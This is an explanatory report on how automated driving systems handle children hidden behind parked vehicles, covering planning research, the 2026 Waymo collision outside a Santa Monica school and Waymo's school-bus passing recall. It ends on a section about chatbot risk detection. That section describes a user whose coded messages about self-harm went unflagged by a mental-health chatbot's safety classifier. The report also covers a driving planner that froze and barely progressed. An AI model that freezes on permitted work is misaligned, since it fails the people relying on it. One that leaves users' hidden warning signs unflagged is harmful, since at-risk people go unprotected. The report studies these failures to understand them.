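A car that kept to these speeds beside every parked vehicle would drive very slowly on most residential streets. Planning methods let it go faster by making assumptions about what people will do, so their safety depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

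### Imagining a hidden pedestrian

A planner can act as if someone were behind the van. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) gives an imagined road user a range of possible starting positions and speeds, then computes the reachable set from all of them. A hidden child could start anywhere behind the van, so after running for one second at 4 metres per second, the reachable set is the whole hidden area plus a 4-metre border.

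Assumptions about this imagined person vary widely. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allows "phantom" pedestrians anywhere in the hidden area and assumes that they break the rules, since a rule-breaker might go anywhere a law-abiding person might. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) explicitly assumes that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code, so its safety argument does not cover a child chasing a ball.

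A pedestrian's reachable set also depends on the top speed the planner assumes. *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021) tested a parking-garage planner with top walking speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A child running at 4 metres per second would soon be outside even the largest of those sets.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured what this kind of caution costs. They inserted hidden road users into recorded traffic and simulated how different driving programs coped. In 61 of the encounters with pedestrians, they found no safe manoeuvre once the pedestrian was in view, so the car had to act earlier. Three versions of the same simple driving program did as follows:

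| Version | Collisions | Distance covered in 4 seconds without the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to visible traffic | 100% | 41 m |
| Drives more slowly everywhere | 12% | 24 m |
| Imagines hidden hazards | 24% | 17 m |

Imagining hazards slowed the car more than driving slowly everywhere did, and it prevented fewer collisions. It did relatively better in encounters with hidden vehicles, where the car covered 49 metres, compared with 37 when it drove slowly everywhere, but still collided more often (16% against 11%). This was only one simple version of the method, but it shows that more elaborate caution is not always better.

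A car can rule out some of the hidden people it might otherwise plan for by remembering what it has seen. If the space behind the van was empty a second ago, anyone there now must have arrived since. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes earlier work that uses successive observations to update the limit on how fast someone could emerge.

It also matters that the car remembers a child who has walked out of view behind a van. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows an existing planner that stopped accounting for a road user as soon as another vehicle hid them, then chose a path that crossed the one they took. A planner that kept estimating the hidden road user's position left more room.

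### Keeping a way out

A car does not need to brake for every pedestrian who might appear, as long as it can still brake later. Contingency planners therefore prepare two paths. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an exploration path makes progress and a fallback path leads to safety. Both start from the same position and speed, and both must avoid any space that obstacles could occupy.

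The fallback can be simple. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the planner makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and its fallback is to brake as hard as possible after one more planning cycle. If braking then would still stop the car in time, the car can carry on until the next cycle and check again. In one simulation, the car stopped before reaching a stationary vehicle hidden just beyond the crest of a hill.

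This avoids unnecessary braking, but the car still has to drive slowly beside the van, because it must be able to complete the fallback within the distance it can see. The fallback also relies on assumptions. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) backs up a plan based on probabilities with a worst-case plan, but its worst case still assumes that other vehicles follow certain traffic rules.

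### What is reasonable to expect?

Human drivers do not plan for everything a person could physically do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation about a standard for automated cars, asks whether a driver would expect a nearby pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment. The standard, IEEE 2846, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, expressed as limits on how they move. Developers must take these assumptions into account in their safety models.

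Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a well-known model of this kind. It calculates how much distance a car needs if everyone else stays within the assumed limits. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v behind another at speed w. It may accelerate at a rate g during its reaction time t, after which it brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The minimum gap is

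vt + gt²/2 + (v + gt)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

If the obstacle ahead is stationary and the car does not accelerate, this becomes vt + v²/(2b), the same stopping distance as before. A separate rule requires the car to be careful where visibility is limited.

The model's assumed limits determine who is responsible for a collision as well as how much distance the car keeps. If a pedestrian moves faster than the assumed limit, the car may hit them without breaking any of the model's rules. An IEEE white paper on applying the standard to such models accepts that transport will always carry some risk.

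The limits can be taken from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does this for four scenarios and leaves hidden road users for later work. Limits that fit almost everyone may still fit children badly. Suppose a limit covers 99.9% of recorded pedestrians, and 1% of them are children. If everyone outside the limit is a child, it fails for one child in ten. A separate limit for children would solve this, but only where the car recognises a child or assumes that one may be there.

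*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that IEEE 2846 leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine its assumptions and does not specify how those assumptions should change with the conditions a car is built for. A manufacturer therefore has to decide whether a school street needs stricter assumptions. An amendment published in May 2026 covers additional scenarios and road users, according to IEEE (2026).

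### Limiting the probability of a collision

A planner can also accept a small chance of collision and look for the most efficient path within that limit. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used a limit of 1% for a small drone flying around a person in a room. That would be much too high for a car, which would hit about ten pedestrians in 1,000 encounters if it used the full 1% each time. A fixed limit also applies equally to a gentle bump and a collision at 30 mph, whereas a caution threshold takes severity into account.

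The probability is an approximation. An exact figure would have to cover every route the person might take, so the drone's planner calculates the risk at each future moment and uses the highest. If a path included three moments with independent risks of 1% each, the total risk would be almost 3%, but the planner would treat it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method is optimistic, but argue that frequent replanning reduces the danger.

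A more basic problem is that the forecast may be wrong. Their answer is to make the planner less confident when a person stops behaving as the model expects. The model assigns each possible action u a probability proportional to

e^(βQ(u)),

where Q(u) measures how well the action serves the goal that the model attributes to the person. The number β represents confidence in the model. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. When it is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

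Suppose someone five metres from a doorway can step one metre towards it, away from it, or to either side. With β at 10, the model gives a step towards the door a probability of almost 1, and a step to the left a chance of about one in 59,000. With β at 0.05, each of the four steps has a chance of roughly one in four. If the person steps to the left, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the low β over the high one by about 15,000. The forecast then spreads over many more positions, so the planner keeps the drone further away.

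Fisac and colleagues tested this on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying near each walker. In one set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that the planner did not know about. The drone that adjusted its confidence, β, almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β reached its goal several seconds sooner.

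The method makes the car drive more cautiously only after a person has done something unexpected. This works for a drunk man weaving along the pavement, because his first few steps show that he is moving unpredictably. A child who stands still and then bolts gives no such warning, so the car still needs to slow down in advance.

### Looking for more information

A cautious driver can also try to find out whether anyone is there. The simulated driver that drifted left to see behind a parked vehicle is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. It scores each plan by adding its pragmatic value, which is how well the plan would achieve preferred outcomes, to its epistemic value, which is how much the plan would change what the driver believes. The driver then picks the plan with the lowest "expected free energy", which is the negative of that sum.

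For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is behind a parked vehicle, the most that a look can be expected to teach the driver is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the probability of "yes". At 20%, this comes to 0.72 bits. At 0%, it is zero, so the falsely certain driver simulated by Engström and colleagues had no reason to move over for a better view.

When the simulated car could only drive straight, pragmatic value alone made it slow down, because a lower speed would let it avoid a collision without harsh braking. Epistemic value made no difference, since the driver would find out about the pedestrian anyway by moving forward. When the car could also move sideways, epistemic value drew it to the left.

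Simple geometry explains why moving left helps. Suppose a child stands one metre beyond the far end of a van and half a metre in from its side. A camera passing one metre from the van first sees the child from three metres away, measured along the road. If the car moves half a metre further out, the camera sees the child from four metres away. With a half-second reaction, that raises the speed from which the car can stop from about 9 to 11 mph. (The positions are invented, and the camera is at the very front of the car.)

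In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) turned the idea into a planner for automated cars. They tested it on simulated pedestrians who behaved erratically behind a bus-sized obstacle. Some hesitated, some started slowly and then sped up, and the rest turned back halfway, stopped in the road or rushed out at the last moment.

The planner represents its uncertainty with 100 imagined versions of the scene, some with a pedestrian and some without. Without a correction, it would discard each version in which the pedestrian had already walked into view, because the real road was still empty. After a few seconds, nearly all the versions with a pedestrian would be gone, and the planner could become less cautious even though a pedestrian might still be out of sight. In one run without the correction, the car sped up for this reason and hit the pedestrian. The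 correction moves each imagined pedestrian back to their starting point until the car has seen that spot.

A second addition makes some of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, reverse or freeze, so that each plan has to cope with surprises. In 600 runs per planner, the results were:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time for a successful pass |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to visible pedestrians | 82% | 6.5 s |
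| Always slows to a fixed speed near the obstacle | 41% | 7.8 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 28% | 4.2 s |
| Active inference | 5% | 8.7 s |

The fixed rule did worst with pedestrians who rushed out, hitting 87% of them, whereas the active inference planner hit none. That planner did worst with people who started slowly and then sped up, colliding in 15% of those runs. Raising the share of imagined pedestrians who behaved abnormally from 30% to 80% reduced that collision rate to 2%, but the average pass with such pedestrians went from 8.7 seconds to 10.4.

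These results depend heavily on the planner's starting probability that a pedestrian is there. Every run included a pedestrian, and the planner started at 80%. When it started at 20%, the figure used in the double-parked vehicle simulation, it collided in 29% of runs, and when it started at zero, it collided in 75%. Most parked buses don't hide somebody about to run out, and the tests did not measure how much time the car would lose by slowing for those buses. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could set the starting probability from the scene, for example by raising it for a bus stopped at a crossing. The planner's performance would then be limited by how accurately the model estimates how often such scenes hide a pedestrian.

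### Training a planner to be cautious

Engineers who design a planner by hand can set its caution with numbers. Engström and colleagues' driver model has a preferred speed of 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1, and a preferred acceleration of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At each step, a departure of x from a preference with standard deviation σ adds a penalty of x²/(2σ²). Driving 2 metres per second too slowly adds a penalty of 2, and so does braking at 1 m/s². Engineers can make the car slow down more readily by increasing the standard deviation for speed. They can't do this so directly in a neural network that turns camera images into a path, so its caution has to come from training.

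Many such networks learn by imitating human drivers, but ordinary driving contains very few emergencies. When Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 recorded traffic clips, they found only three conflicts that qualified for their tests. They then gave extra training to a learned planner called LatentDriver. Training on more human driving did not reduce collisions, which went from 73% to 78% in 484 encounters where a car could still avoid a crash after the hazard appeared. When simulated emergencies with safe responses made up half of the training data, collisions fell to 24%.

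The planner also drove more slowly. With the hazards removed, it covered 58 metres in eight seconds, compared with 71 for the version trained on human driving alone. But slower driving explains only part of the improvement. In the encounters where it travelled at least as far as the other version, it collided 42% of the time, compared with 77% for the other version.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, created emergencies by adding a parked vehicle and a pedestrian to 3D reconstructions of real streets. A simple program demonstrated what to do by slowing the car to 4 metres per second (about 9 mph) before it reached the parked vehicle, then braking half a second after the pedestrian appeared. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 3 metres, including the distance it travels during the half-second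 delay.

The researchers trained a planner called ReCogDrive in five rounds, each time adding more cases where it still failed. Its collision-free rate rose from 39% to 77%. Most of the improvement came from slowing before the parked vehicle. Its score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 4.5% to 18.5%, so it may still respond poorly when someone runs out where it had no reason to slow.

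Luo and colleagues also made a copy of each scene with the pedestrian removed, to teach the planner when not to brake. When they left these copies out of the training, the planner learned to brake indiscriminately. Its collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress score on roads with no pedestrian fell from 67% to 22%.

A planner can also produce safe plans in tests but cause collisions when it controls the car. After training, AutoVLA, another planner in the study, produced more collision-free plans when the researchers tested it at fixed points along an approach. But when its plans controlled the simulated car, its collisions with pedestrians rose from 36% to 75% of runs. Small errors had probably put the car in positions that the demonstrations never covered. Two further rounds of training, with the planner controlling the car, reduced collisions to 12% of runs.

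On a test track, a full-size car controlled by ReCogDrive safely passed a pedestrian dummy in one of five trials before training and four of five after. With so few trials, an improvement this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The version with the further training had done best in simulation, but it passed the dummy safely in only two of five trials.

One in five simulated pedestrians in these tests looked like a child, but every pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The planner may have learned what a child looks like behind a van, but not that a child may stop, turn back or run.

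In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by trial and error in a simulator instead of from demonstrations, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. The size of the penalty relative to the reward plays the same role as the harm and cost in the caution threshold, and the simulated pedestrians determine the probability. The planner will tend to be too cautious if the simulated pedestrians run out far more often than real people do, and it won't learn to be cautious if they never run out.

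Simulated pedestrians can also be less challenging than their descriptions suggest. In the busiest test in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 40% of the 50 pedestrians crossed unexpectedly and 40% ran, but the runners moved at 6 km/h (1.7 metres per second), less than half the speed of a running child.

A planner may also learn a behavior that works only some of the time. The reinforcement-learning planner in Chen and colleagues' comparison took almost the same path around the pedestrian whenever they appeared. It avoided every pedestrian who rushed out but hit about a third of those who didn't.

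### When caution stops the car

A car can avoid hitting anyone by staying still. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, a planner called LAW never hit a pedestrian before its extra training, because it made only 4% of the normal progress. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot guards against so many movements people might make that no path seems safe.

If a car had to be certain of stopping before anyone could reach its path, it could not drive down an ordinary street. Someone standing 2 metres from its path, for example, could run in front of it in half a second at 4 metres per second. A car with a half-second reaction time would not yet have begun to brake, so under that rule it could not drive past this person at any speed.

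A car can plan for only the movements that are plausible given what the person is doing. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of a pedestrian on a zebra crossing with two automated cars approaching. The usual reachable set, which covers everywhere the pedestrian could be within a given time, is so large that both cars have to wait. A set based on recordings of pedestrians behaving the same way is smaller, so traffic can move sooner. But it may be too small for a child if the recordings contain mostly adults.

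Better prediction may not be enough in a crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that a robot could freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone was going. In a dense crowd, gaps often open only because people make room for one another. If a robot's planner doesn't account for people making room for it, the robot finds no gap and takes extreme evasive action.

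Some planners therefore rely on people to cooperate. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a method that plans the robot's and people's paths together, assuming that everyone will adjust. It also describes robots that use speech or a light touch to ask people to let them through. The robot in *L2B* (2020) learns to balance safety against speed, and can address people nearby to clear a path.

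*Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians are likely to make a robot freeze and steers it around the area they will occupy, without relying on their cooperation. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre. A car has less freedom to steer around people because it usually has to stay in its lane.

Most adults can reasonably be expected to wait at the kerb or step back when a car edges forward, but it is dangerous to expect this of a toddler or a very drunk man. German and Austrian courts let drivers trust other people only until something suggests that they shouldn't, and a planner could do the same. It could start by assuming that an adult will make room, then lower its confidence in that prediction, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does, if the person keeps walking. It should not start with that assumption for a small child.

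## How is a car's caution around children judged?

Most of the evidence concerns what a car does once a child is in view, or whether it obeys a fixed rule such as stopping for a school bus. Whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child came into view is harder to judge, and there is no agreed way to measure it yet.

Crash statistics build up too slowly to show how cautious a car is around children. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate that American drivers have one police-reported collision per half-million miles. About 28% of these collisions injure someone, which is one injury crash every 1.8 million miles, and few of those involve a child on foot. A single collision with a child therefore gets a lot of attention.

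### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

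These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and a school camera. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA gave a slightly different account, in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. In both accounts, she came from behind a tall stopped vehicle.

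The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone. The car could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with ordinary acceleration, so the published facts do not show that it was speeding.

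NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", a broader question than whether it kept to the speed limit. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It plans to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it obeys speed limits. It also plans to examine what the car did after the impact.

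Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, lists all aspects of the crash as under investigation. A Reuters story of 9 November, republished by Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

### Under 6 mph instead of 14?

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It says a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at that speed, because a car's energy increases with the square of its speed.

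The 6 mph figure comes from Waymo, but it fits what the NTSB saw on video, where the car stopped "almost immediately" after the impact. A car travelling at 6 mph and braking hard at 7 m/s² stops within about half a metre, while one travelling at 14 mph needs nearly 3 metres.

The figure for the human driver is also plausible. If both drivers brake equally hard, they differ only in when they start. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's claim implies that its car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have.

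However, the comparison gives both drivers the same starting speed. The table below shows what happens when that speed changes. It assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds for the automated car and 0.8 seconds for the human, and a child who appears 7.4 metres ahead. These values are invented, but they reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds when the car starts at 17 mph.

| Speed when the child appears | Impact speed, automated car | Impact speed, attentive human |
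|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |

The automated car does at least as well as the human in every row. But a human who passed the queue at 13 mph would have avoided the child, whereas the automated car approached at 17 mph and hit her despite its faster reactions.

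The automated car would also have stopped from 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. This result does not depend on the invented reaction time. Even if the car reacted instantly, the highest speed from which it could have stopped would be

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph,

and any delay in reacting makes that speed slightly higher. The calculation does assume that the child appears at the same distance and that the brakes reach full force at once. In reality, a slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out, so the calculation can't prove that 15 mph would have prevented this collision. It does show that a difference of 2 mph can decide whether a car hits a child at all.

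Driving more slowly would have delayed the car only a little. A car takes two seconds longer to cover 50 metres of queuing traffic at 13 mph than at 17 mph.

In Waymo's defence, its car was already 8 mph below the limit, and many people would have driven faster. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, as saying that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. This is a fair point about ordinary drivers, but a careful driver who had just stopped outside the school might still have gone more slowly past a line of cars with children getting out.

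### NIEON: the same speed, a human reaction

Waymo did not name the "peer-reviewed model" behind its figure of 14 mph. Engineers compare automated cars with a reference driver, which is a computer model of a competent human. Waymo's established reference driver at the time was NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict.

NIEON has two parts. The first estimates when a person would react. Earlier models often used a fixed reaction time, but people react faster or slower depending on how surprising and urgent the situation is, so Waymo's researchers fitted this part to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. The second part represents how the person would then brake and steer.

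NIEON is a demanding standard for emergency reactions because it never looks away. Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a driver who "does not exist in the human population". The four researchers, who all worked for Waymo, tested the company's software and NIEON in simulations of 16 conflicts they had reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. A lead of two collisions in 16 is small, but the software also left less injury risk than NIEON in every case.

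NIEON copies the automated car's behaviour, including its speed, up to the moment the conflict begins. Scanlon and colleagues did this to separate conflict avoidance from collision avoidance, and they used NIEON to test only collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance means staying out of trouble, for example by keeping to the speed limit and allowing for places the driver can't see into. Collision avoidance means braking or swerving once trouble has started.

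NHTSA's question about the Santa Monica collision mostly concerns the first. If Waymo's car had passed the queue at 25 mph, NIEON would also have started at 25 mph, and the car would probably still have compared well with it, as in the last row of the table. A car could therefore beat this reference driver in every test and still drive too fast past schools.

### Can Waymo's newer model judge anticipation?

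In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying model, which builds on the simulated driver that slowed down beside a parked vehicle and uses the same theory, active inference. NIEON mainly models when someone reacts, whereas ReD also models what they do and how they adjust as events unfold.

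At each time step, the simulated driver first looks at the other vehicle. It has to infer the vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how fast its image is growing. The driver can't detect growth below a certain rate so, like the children in the London looming tests, it can miss a slow change in a distant car.

Next, the driver predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first, it gives more weight to paths that follow the rules, such as those that stay in lane. Otherwise, it would brake or swerve for harmless traffic. Once the other vehicle has broken a rule, the driver treats further violations as plausible too. German courts' principle of trust works in much the same way.

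The driver then checks whether its current plan still suits the situation. A plan that now seems likely to end in a crash generates "surprise", which adds up from one moment to the next. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops the plan and makes a new one. If surprise builds up at a steady rate s and the threshold is θ, this takes

θ/s

seconds, so a driver who is twice as surprised replans in half the time. This is how the model produces reaction times that vary with the danger, without anyone having to specify them for each scenario.

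Finally, the driver compares a limited number of new plans, because people can't consider every option in an emergency. It prefers plans that avoid a collision or make it less severe, keep a safe margin, stay in lane, hold the desired speed and need little braking or steering. Switching between the accelerator and the brake takes at least 0.2 seconds, since a human driver has to move a foot.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three kinds of conflict:

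| Conflict | Human data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle in front brakes suddenly | Pooled studies of braking times, plus real driving recorded in the US and Africa | Fitting |
| An oncoming vehicle cuts across the lane | A driving-simulator study in the UK | Fitting |
| A vehicle from the right fails to give way | A driving-simulator study in Canada | Testing, with the same settings |

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match the first two, then left them unchanged for the third. They report that the model closely reproduced when people reacted, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. The third comparison is the most convincing, because the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit it. But all three conflicts were with other vehicles, so none tested the model with a pedestrian, such as a child who is hidden until the last second.

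Waymo says ReD can also model "proactive avoidance", meaning how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. This is possible in principle, since the model already tends to avoid situations in which a crash could become inevitable, and its predecessor slowed down for a pedestrian who might have been behind a parked vehicle. However, the human data cover only how people respond after another driver has done something dangerous, not how fast careful people drive past a queue outside a school, so they can't confirm that ReD would choose a realistic speed there.

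ReD's speed would also depend on settings that somebody has to choose. If the assumed chance of a hidden child were close to zero, ReD would pass the queue at nearly full speed, and a fast automated car would look careful in comparison. The assumption that others follow the rules is reasonable about a driver in the next lane, but a reference driver that expects every child to wait at the kerb would be a poor standard for caution.

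A fairer test would start well before the danger appears and let the reference driver set its own speed. To prepare it, researchers could record how careful drivers approach school queues with and without visible children. People outside Waymo could try this, because the company has made the research code available for non-commercial use. Independent tests would be especially useful because four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo. The company says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models.

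### Child dummies on a test track

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tests how they respond to a child-sized dummy emerging from behind parked vehicles. In the long-standing version of the test, the dummy moves at 5 km/h into the path of a car travelling at a set speed of up to 60 km/h. If the car didn't brake, the middle of its front would hit the dummy. The car scores points for stopping in time and, at higher speeds, for slowing down enough before the impact.

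The dummy moves at 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, about a third of the speed of a child running at 4 metres per second. Suppose it comes into view one metre from the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. The dummy takes 1.4 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path, while a running child would take less than half a second. At 30 km/h, a car on course to hit the dummy is about 11 metres away when the dummy appears. With a half-second reaction time and hard braking, the car needs about 9 metres to stop, so it could stop in time. If a running child appeared at the same spot, the child would reach the middle of the car's path before the car started braking.

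Like a comparison with NIEON, the test measures only emergency braking, because the tester sets the car's speed. A car gets no credit for slowing down when it detects the parked vehicles. The overall ratings also combine this test with many others, so a car can have a high pedestrian score without doing well when a child is hidden.

A track test can measure anticipation if the car drives itself on the approach, as it did in Luo and colleagues' trials. It would be more informative with additional runs that have parked vehicles but no child, to measure how much the car slows down unnecessarily.

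### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. The rule applies whether or not they can see a child, so a self-driving car only has to recognise the bus and stay stopped, without predicting what a child will do. This also makes failures easier to count.

Waymo's cars have often failed to stay stopped for school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the problem to a software release deployed widely in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

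Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

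The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo didn't finish updating its fleet until 17 November.

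But the violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin's count had risen to 23 and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Austin district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students were using school buses.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Stopping and asking was the right response to uncertainty, but one wrong answer was enough to make the car drive on. A safer design might require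 stronger evidence to drive on than to keep waiting, because a needless wait behind a bus does far less harm than hitting a child.

The five other vehicles also show why human behaviour can be a poor standard. A robotaxi could pass stopped buses less often than the average driver and still break a law meant to protect children. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

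On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

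Most of the incidents came after the software fix, but that could be true even if the weekly rate had dropped, because the fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted nearly a year and included most of a school year. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Still, the later incidents show that the update did not solve the whole problem.

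Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. It is encouraging if correct, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the authorities to act on it. Schools were also closed for part of that time. Illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped buses would be a better measure, and Waymo's cars could probably supply most of the data.

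### Speed in school zones

NHTSA is also considering a petition, received in September 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the petitioner supplied three videos as evidence, and lists no crashes or injuries. On 9 October, the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The allegation is unproven, but checking it should be easier than judging whether a car was cautious enough in Santa Monica. Investigators would mainly need the cars' logged speeds, the posted limits and the hours when each school zone was active.

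## How can an assistant tell that a user is at risk?

An assistant has to rely mainly on what the user writes. It can interpret each message using the conversation so far, and some assistants also use notes from earlier conversations or account data, such as the times of day when someone is active. A good detector can catch most users who openly say they are suicidal, but these users are so rare that most of its alarms will still be false. This limits what an assistant can reasonably do in response to an alarm.

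### What an assistant can observe

Sometimes the current message alone is enough to show that a user is at risk. Someone who writes that they intend to kill themselves tonight has given a clear warning, whatever they said before.

Other messages make sense only when read with earlier ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, who explained a private code to it. Shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages because they didn't mention self-harm or suicide.

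A user may also show signs of danger in one conversation and make a worrying request in another. To connect them, OpenAI gives ChatGPT "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about the earlier signs. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual mistake in a note could distort every later conversation that uses it, and an accurate note can be out of date within hours.

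Account data can help estimate lasting facts about a user, such as whether they are under 18, but it reveals little about how they feel at a given moment.

### Classifiers and the model's own judgement

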